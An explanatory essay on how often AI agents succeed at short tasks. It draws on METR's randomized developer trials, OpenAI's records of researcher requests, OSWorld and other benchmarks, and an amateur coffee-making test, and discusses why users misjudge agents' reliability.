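Domenic's 19 tasks were part of a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers contributed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Domenic chose tasks estimated at two hours or less, recorded the screen throughout, and earned $150 an hour.

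The developers did different tasks with and without AI, so METR could not compare times directly. Instead, it used a statistical model to predict the logarithm of the time each task took from whether AI was allowed and from the developer's own time estimate, a measure of the task's difficulty. With this model, METR (2026) estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed that AI had sped them up, a point Bowley (2026) emphasizes in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

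Domenic's explanation is that working with an agent felt like a game of getting it to do everything with as little help as possible, whereas without AI Domenic simply wrote code. The game made repetitive work more engaging but no faster. When reviewing written reports of each task, Domenic noticed how much time the agents' mistakes had wasted.

One of Domenic's AI-allowed tasks took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of the estimated 30 minutes, and another took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. Estimates for the tasks without AI were also wrong. An infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60, and a bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20. Domenic therefore trusts the average over all the tasks more than any single comparison.

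Someone who had maintained a program since 2012 overestimated how long the six-minute fix would take by a factor of three. A claim about "tasks of a few minutes" therefore depends on two guesses, how often the AI succeeded and how many minutes the job would have taken a person.

The trial measured time, so the 19% slowdown does not show what share of requests failed. An agent may produce code that the developer keeps, but only after so much waiting, checking and re-prompting that writing it by hand would have been quicker. METR (2025) worried at the time that people would overgeneralize the result to mean that AI tools were not capable or useful.

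The effect also varied widely around the average. A re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the average slowdown at 10% to 20% and the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. It found a spread wide enough to include both large speedups and large slowdowns, even with the AI of early 2025. Two developers could therefore report opposite effects from the same tools and both be right about their own work.

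### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

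METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some tasks and developers were missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand, in case METR assigned them to the group without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, though METR thinks its lower pay of $50 an hour also put people off.

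The tasks that did reach METR also had problems. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Some switched to other work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI, so the finished work was not always comparable.

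Posts on social media presented the 18% as a measured productivity boost. Bowley correctly objects that METR said the data were too compromised for that. METR does think developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than its estimates from a year before indicated, and that its raw figures probably understate the gain. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration". The direction seems right, since developers expected AI to help a lot on most of the missing tasks. However, these were only expectations, and earlier members of the group had been wrong about how much AI would help them.

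Self-reports have since grown more extreme. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The two estimates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the staff were wrong, but using the 12 as a measure of the company's progress would greatly overstate it.

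All this evidence is about people who overrated AI. There is less evidence that people underrate it. But the trial shows that a developer can use AI on familiar code for weeks and still be wrong about its basic effect, which is a reason to distrust unrecorded impressions of failure as well as success.

### What OpenAI's own requests show

OpenAI's measurements avoid much of this problem because they use records of what its researchers asked agents to do, rather than what the researchers remember. According to OpenAI's September 2026 description, an AI agent read the sessions and classified the outcomes, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could establish, and its chart left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes that the November figures use an updated method.

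Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter a good deal for small jobs. When someone asks for a one-line change, glances at it and moves on, there is little record of whether it was right, so many easy successes may be missing from the data. Jobs that a researcher gave up on and finished by hand may also be missing, and it is hard to say which is more common.

OpenAI highlights two bands of long tasks, with October rates of 46% for two to four hours and 35% for four to eight. A METR-style curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66. The curve gives 80% at 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure, and 91% at four minutes.

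That would mean about one failure in eleven small jobs, but the estimate comes from extending a line through two points far beyond them. The March figures, 23% and 13%, show how unreliable this is. They give a 50% horizon of only 51 minutes, yet the predicted success rate at four minutes is 93%, slightly higher than in October. Agents are unlikely to have become worse at small jobs while improving so much at large ones. It is more likely that researchers changed what they delegated, which OpenAI says may have happened, or that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks.

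Success also varied greatly by type of work. The table combines the rates that OpenAI highlights with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover broader categories of work than the others.

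| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The success rate differs by 54 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while doubling the length of a task, from the two-to-four-hour band to the next, lowers it by only 11. Task length may explain some of the difference between rows, if monitoring jobs tend to be short and serving code tends to take long. Still, two people in one company, using the same model, could disagree about whether it usually works. A developer whose small requests all concern serving code might find that most of them fail, while a colleague who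 mainly asks technical questions might see few failures.

Some OpenAI researchers also said that agents produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before building on it, according to Infobae. TechRadar adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. If the classifier, which is itself an AI, misses such mistakes, the success rates are too high.

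The same researchers value their agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. OpenAI sells these agents and the trades were hypothetical, but the researchers' enthusiasm is hard to dismiss altogether.

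Yet by OpenAI's own figures, these agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so an agent can evidently be useful without being reliable. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak use, and with that many running, one failure matters little. Domenic made the same point about jsdom. An agent stuck on linter errors wastes the time of someone watching it, but hardly matters to someone busy reviewing the work of eight others. Users' delight or exasperation is therefore weak evidence for success rates of "almost 100%" or "not even 50%".

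### How a 90% success rate can feel like 50%

Suppose a developer gives an agent 30 small jobs in a week and it completes 27 of them. The three failures each take up half an hour, so the developer remembers them all. The successes take seconds to check, and by Friday the developer remembers perhaps three of them. The developer could then sincerely report that the agent fails about half the time. These numbers are invented but plausible.

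The stories people share have a similar bias. People post about impressive results, such as a vector search built from a one-sentence prompt, and about absurd mistakes, but rarely about routine successes, such as an agent renaming a variable correctly.

The success rates developers see also depend on which jobs they hand over. Suppose an agent completes 95% of ordinary small jobs but only 40% of those on which the developer is already stuck. A developer who delegates everything, and is stuck on one job in ten, will see it succeed about 90% of the time. One who uses the agent only when stuck will see 40%, and can accurately report "not even 50%". But some developers in METR's second trial said they now took on different kinds of task that suited AI, which would make the agents look more reliable than they are on the full range of work.

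It also matters which AI people have in mind. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. This is a striking failure on a question that a person could answer in seconds. But the question was close to a trick, and the article does not name the chatbots, so readers can't tell whether they included the best models of the time.

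An employer's rules can limit which tools a developer knows. Domenic worked on Google's Chrome browser and could not use Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot there. When Google released its own command-line agent in June 2025, Domenic tried it for a week. It ran out of memory because it searched files inefficiently, and its editing tool mishandled spaces and line breaks. Someone who wanted a three-minute fix still didn't get one, but these faults were in the software around the model, so a better model would not necessarily have prevented them.

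iLoveOncall, the commenter who wrote "not even 50%", may still have been right. The commenter may have been using the best model available on difficult code and remembered the results accurately. But someone whose agent succeeded nine times in ten could just as well have written the same sentence.

### A log that would test the claim

A developer could test the "not even 50%" claim with little effort. They would list every job they expected to take under five minutes, in the order the jobs came up, and write a sentence for each on what would count as done. They would then toss a coin to decide whether to do the job by hand and time it, or give it to a named model. The times for the jobs done by hand would show whether such jobs really took a few minutes. For the jobs given to the model, the developer would record whether the first result was good enough to keep, and count any follow-up prompts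 separately. Ideally, a colleague would grade the work without knowing who or what had done it.

Twenty requests to the model would be enough for a first answer. If its true success rate were 50%, it would complete 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time, compared with about 80% of the time if the true rate were 80%. At a dozen small jobs a day, the whole log of about 40 jobs would take less than a week. Establishing a rate of "almost 100%" would take far longer, because testing for 99% reliability requires about 300 varied tasks.

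One developer's log would cover only one program and one person's habits, so we would learn more from 30 developers with 20 requests each than from one developer with 600. The coin toss would also face the problem METR had in its second trial, because many developers now refuse to do some jobs by hand. This should matter less for five-minute jobs than for 20-hour ones.

METR's 2025 trial came close to this design. Developers listed real tasks in advance, METR assigned them at random, and the work was recorded. But the tasks could be much longer than a few minutes, and the main result was time saved or lost. OpenAI's records include many real requests sorted by length, but an AI judged them and the unclear cases are missing.

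Transcripts, the records that coding agents keep of each session, may be the most practical substitute. METR has begun to explore automated transcript analysis to estimate how much time agents save. A sample of consecutive transcripts would include routine successes as well as memorable failures, and collecting it would not require anyone to work without AI. However, it would not show whether a developer rewrote the code a week later, or which tasks a developer never delegated because an agent had failed at something similar.

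## Short tasks outside software

Most jobs that take a person a few minutes have nothing to do with programming, such as moving a meeting, filling in a form, looking for a receipt in an inbox or making a drink. METR's sentence of March 2025 referred to "tasks" in general, but the closest its evidence came to an everyday errand was looking up facts on Wikipedia. Four months later, METR had success rates for other kinds of work, and those for jobs done through a computer's screen were far below 100%.

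### Horizons in other fields

METR's usual method needs a pass or a fail for every model on every task, but most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) therefore estimates horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. If a benchmark reported separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, the paper fits both a horizon and a slope. If it reported only one percentage, the paper uses the average slope from METR's own tasks, where the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time human time doubles, and finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. Tested on METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

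The human times came from a mix of methods. For one set of math problems, Kwa timed himself using a small app he built. For a contest exam, he estimated how long each question should take, based partly on having taken the exam four times.

The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, math contests and competitive programming, similar to those on METR's software tasks. Horizons for visual computer use, meaning work done by looking at a screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter, somewhere between half a minute and five minutes. The best agents of early 2025 would therefore have failed about half or more of the four-minute tasks of this kind.

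METR was unsure why. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined, which suggests poor tools or poor perception rather than poor judgment. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which agents can read a page's underlying structure as text instead of having to find buttons in a picture. METR's January 2026 note gave poor perception as an example of the causes, and the WebArena result suggests there were others.

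In some fields, short tasks are no easier for AI than long ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given the large difference in length. On another video benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 seconds to a minute. Video length differs from the time a person needs to answer a question about the video, so these results don't directly test METR's measure. But METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps than questions about short ones. If so, there is little reason for success to fall as videos get longer.

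These results all come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field because they are inexpensive to run and score, so developers can train on similar tasks. The benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. Hardly any of them test the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Two-minute jobs on a desktop computer

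Computer use is the best test of the claim about short tasks, because the jobs are ordinary and short. In *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks released in April 2024, an agent gets an instruction and a working Linux desktop. It might have to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or fill the background of an image with green. A program then checks whether the resulting files and settings are correct. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands).

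College students completed about 72% of the tasks, in a median time of about 112 seconds. The best model at the benchmark's release completed 12%, and the best systems of spring 2025 completed a little over 40%.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. The table shows some of these results, all on the version of the benchmark that its developers revised in July 2025.

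| Agent | Date of result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 2026 | 81% |
| Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can also write code | July 2026 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86% |

In March 2025, METR described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as reliable on tasks of up to a few minutes, but the model failed almost two-thirds of a set of desktop tasks with a median length of about two minutes. The Hacker News commenter's phrase "not even 50%" would have been accurate for that model on these tasks. By December 2025, when the commenter used it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two-thirds of them.

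The best agents now complete 86% of the tasks, a higher share than the students did. The comparison is loose because the students worked from the original instructions and had to learn some unfamiliar programs, but these agents are clearly no longer generally incompetent at using a mouse.

### What the remaining failures consist of

Errors in the benchmark account for some of the remaining 14%. Two researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and judged that about 10% had serious errors. In one, the agent had to find rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th", but the scoring program also required a noon pickup time that wasn't in the instructions. Another task referred to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. Errors can also help the agent. In a task where a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, the scoring program accepts any smaller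 zoom level, including one that makes the text too small to read.

Fable 5's success rate on the sound tasks would be about 96% if it failed every faulty task, and about 84% if lax scoring let it pass them all. The true rate is probably nearer 96%, though the developers keep correcting tasks, so the share of faulty ones may have fallen since the review. Those corrections also make it hard to say how much of the rise in scores reflects better agents. About a tenth of the instructions changed even after the large revision of July 2025, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites.

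Agents can also fail because an instruction is ambiguous. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. Epoch AI's reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the box or the text inside it, and "the first text box" is also unclear on two of the slides, where several boxes are grouped together. The reviewer who knew more about slide conventions found the instruction less confusing. The clicking is trivial, but an agent that guesses the wrong meaning will fail however well it uses the mouse.

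High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that an agent can work by clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with a short program. For example, it can write a few lines of Python to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the values above them. That is fine for someone who just wants the cells filled, but it doesn't help in programs where code can't replace the clicking.

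*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialized agents score close to the maximum on AndroidWorld's simpler phone tasks, which involve a single app. It also describes agents that identify the right button but fail because they tap slightly to one side of it.

METR's shortcut can turn OSWorld scores into rough time horizons. The estimates here assume that every task takes a person 155 seconds, which is the 112-second median lengthened, as METR does, to allow for the tasks people failed. On that assumption, the best score of spring 2025, 42.5%, gives a horizon of just under two minutes, and Fable 5's 86% gives 21 minutes. But if one task in ten were impossible to pass, even an agent that passed all the others would have a horizon of about 33 minutes. OSWorld has become too easy and too faulty to show how far AI's horizon on computer use still trails its horizon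 on software tasks.

Tasks in its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), are much longer. They average more than 250 agent steps, against fewer than 30 before, and most involve at least two applications or services. The median task takes a skilled person roughly 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44% of the 108 tasks, which by the same arithmetic gives it a horizon of about an hour and a quarter. The 16 hours at which METR's software measurements became unreliable in May 2026 is 13 times as long, and a working week is about 32 times as long. The software and computer-use tasks differ in too many ways for the ratio between their horizons to mean much, but it gives no sign that computer use has caught up.

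These long tasks also provide some evidence about short steps. They average about 27 checkpoints each, so a checkpoint represents roughly three and a half minutes of human work. Opus 5 earned 78% of the available credit. It would probably score higher if given each step separately, because an early mistake in a long task can spoil several later checkpoints.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in OpenAI's own testing in September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived*. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this score covers only the offline subset of tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. The score probably includes partial credit, since it is close to the 78% Opus 5 scored with partial credit and far above the 44% it scored without.

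### A two-minute horizon for making coffee

In the same January note, METR remarked that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a "real-world coffee-making time horizon" of only about two minutes. The figure appears to come from a single amateur experiment, described in philh's *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. After someone on Reddit said that robots still can't go into a new house and make a coffee, philh acted as the robot, sending Claude phone photographs of a London flat and carrying out its instructions.

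Claude had trouble finding the kitchen. It then mistook a blue thermos mug for a black French press, and a jar of cocoa powder for instant coffee, although the instant coffee was right next to it. It never asked for a picture of the counter where the kettle stood, so it settled for boiling water in a saucepan. philh got a drinkable cup of coffee after a good deal of help.

A commenter on the post used this to estimate Claude's time horizon, the task length at which it would finish without a failure half the time. The commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from alone and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which gives one failure per 2.3 human minutes. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute, as in Ord's half-life model, the horizon is 2.3 × ln 2, or 1.6 minutes, with a 95% interval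 from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. A 1.6-minute horizon implies about a 5% chance of making the whole cup unaided.

One trial in one kitchen cannot support a stronger conclusion, and the seven minutes may be the wrong comparison because they are for a person standing in the room, who can look around freely. Claude had a few still pictures and could act only by writing instructions. Several readers thought that a person in the same position would also have struggled, and one proposed running the experiment with a person under those limits.

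Newer models have had mixed results in other people's kitchens. One reader reported that Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, though in a smaller and tidier flat. Another got coffee in six minutes with GPT-5.5, whose only plausible mistake was leaving out the step of opening the kettle before turning on the tap. A third tried Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and both failed badly. One suggested reporting the espresso machine to its owner as broken, when the problem was that the button it kept recommending was not the power button.

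This last reader thought the newer models saw much better than Sonnet 4.5 but still reasoned poorly about what they saw. philh noticed something similar in the original attempt, where Claude acted as if things it had not seen did not exist and tried the doors already in view before looking for others. Better vision would help with the cocoa, but it would not make Claude look around more.

philh supplied the hands, so the two-minute horizon does not include the difficulty of physical action at all. METR's comparison across fields includes one physical task, self-driving, and progress there was much slower than on anything done at a desk. Tesla's system doubled its horizon about every 20 months, while most other fields took two to six.

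### Questions that anyone can answer

A single easy question can go wrong in fewer ways than an errand. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 questions that most people can answer without training. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A person would need seconds for the mugs and perhaps half a minute for the sign.

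The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family when one success in four tries was enough, but only 86% of the families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to get all four variants right on all four tries. Some of the smaller, faster models that companies sell for routine use did far worse on this strict measure, and one passed only 18.6% of the families.

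To pass a family, a model must give sixteen correct answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of the families. The actual rate is 86%, so the errors cluster in certain families and are partly systematic. A user who asks one question at a time will get a correct answer about 97% of the time, while someone who automates one kind of question will get either dependable results or, for some kinds, regular errors.

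Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More of the test's questions contain a picture than not (316 of 544), but models also got the picture questions wrong about twice as often as the others. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

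The researchers wrote new exam questions modeled on embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, ranging from GPT-5.5 to the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. The failure also had to look absurd.

This makes 97% an underestimate of how often models answer easy questions correctly in general. Suppose that out of 10,000 easy questions, the five models always get 9,700 right and sometimes get the other 300 wrong. Only those 300 could enter the exam. A new model that scored 97% on them and made no other mistakes would get 99.9% of the 10,000 right. METR's selection for SWAA had the opposite effect, because it removed questions that people had got wrong.

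The filter also makes newer models look better than they are. It picked out the weaknesses of models from the spring, and a later model may have fixed those but have new ones that nobody has looked for. The organizers are running a public competition until 15 December 2026 to collect everyday questions that current models get wrong. When those questions are added to the exam, scores will probably fall, even though no model has become worse.

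*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) concentrates on visual tasks that require looking carefully around a picture, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Within weeks of that paper, Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in OSWorld, so a model can evidently be good at finding a labeled button on a screen but very bad at tracing a line through a tangle. Even a short errand will probably fail if it depends on the weaker skill.

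### Common sense, errands and access

Common sense has been tested less than perception. Only 16 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are in its category for common sense and everyday physics. The chatbots that told a man to walk to the repair shop and leave his car at home understood the question but missed the unstated fact that the car has to get there too. Another category has 52 questions on following strict instructions that go against a model's usual habits. Failures to follow such instructions are probably more common in office work than mistakes like the one about the car.

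AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests AI on office work using questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI figures from November 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 92.5%, since it answered each of the other questions correctly zero to four times. Many of these questions would take a person longer than a few minutes, so the result is only a loose guide to how reliably AI completes shorter tasks.

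OpenAI also has a test of challenging everyday tasks called LifeVal. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, outscored the older GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost, but that ranking doesn't show how often either model succeeds.

Nearly all these tests leave out a large source of failure because they give the model all the access and information it needs. An assistant moving a dentist's appointment needs the calendar and permission to change it, and may have to phone the receptionist. *OSWorld* originally included eight tasks that use Google Drive, and most evaluations now drop them because the accounts are awkward to set up. Dropping them is sensible for a benchmark, but trouble with accounts is also part of why such errands fail in everyday use.

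These failures need different fixes: better vision for a model that confuses cocoa with coffee, and a password for one that can't open the calendar. The missing password isn't evidence of the model's ability or inability, but the user still doesn't get an appointment.

### "Where's my ten-minute AGI?"

Epoch AI published an essay focused on access in 2025, soon after METR's paper. Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take a few minutes, if AI could do most tasks that take a person an hour, and gave three reasons.

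Horizons depend heavily on the field. The same kind of analysis applied to chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though nobody could have delegated an hour of office work to them. On OSWorld, by contrast, agents completed a little over 40% of jobs that took people two minutes.

That example is now out of date, though scores rose more slowly than the essay predicted. It forecast scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but the best result on the official list that December was 72.6%, from a system that made ten attempts and chose among them. No agent passed 85% until July 2026. The essay's broader point has held up well. The gap between Fable 5's 3.5% on careful looking and its 86% on desktop jobs is much wider than any the essay cited.

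The essay's next reason was reliability, because time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are out of date, but the objection still applies. Even the best models, which scored 97% on easy questions, dropped to 86% when they had to be right every time.

The last reason was that real tasks come bundled together. The essay described some of its author's recent emails and what a model would have needed to know to answer them. For a message about a possible job, the model would have needed to know whether the author was interested and when they were free to talk. For a follow-up to an earlier conversation, it would have needed to know what the two people had said. Each reply was easy to write once someone had those facts.

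The essay took this to an absurd conclusion in a thought experiment. Any long job divides into one-second steps, so an AI that could do every one-second task should be able to run the whole economy. This doesn't follow, because dividing a job creates new work. Someone has to pass information between the steps and work out which one went wrong when the result is bad. SWAA's questions are steps that METR has already separated out and supplied with all the information needed to answer them, which is a large part of why models do so well on them.

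Lack of access to calendars and customer records is now much less of an obstacle. Business Today says GPT-6 Astra can organize calendars, fill in online forms and update customer records. According to Digitalic, OpenAI also trained the model to fill routine gaps from context and to ask a question when the answer could change the outcome. This partly solves the problem of the job email, because the model can check the calendar and then ask whether its user is interested.

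However, asking takes up the user's time, and there is little time to save on an email that takes two minutes to write. The essay suggested that full automation might require recording people's in-person conversations so that the model would know what they had discussed. That would raise privacy and security problems that a better model would not solve.
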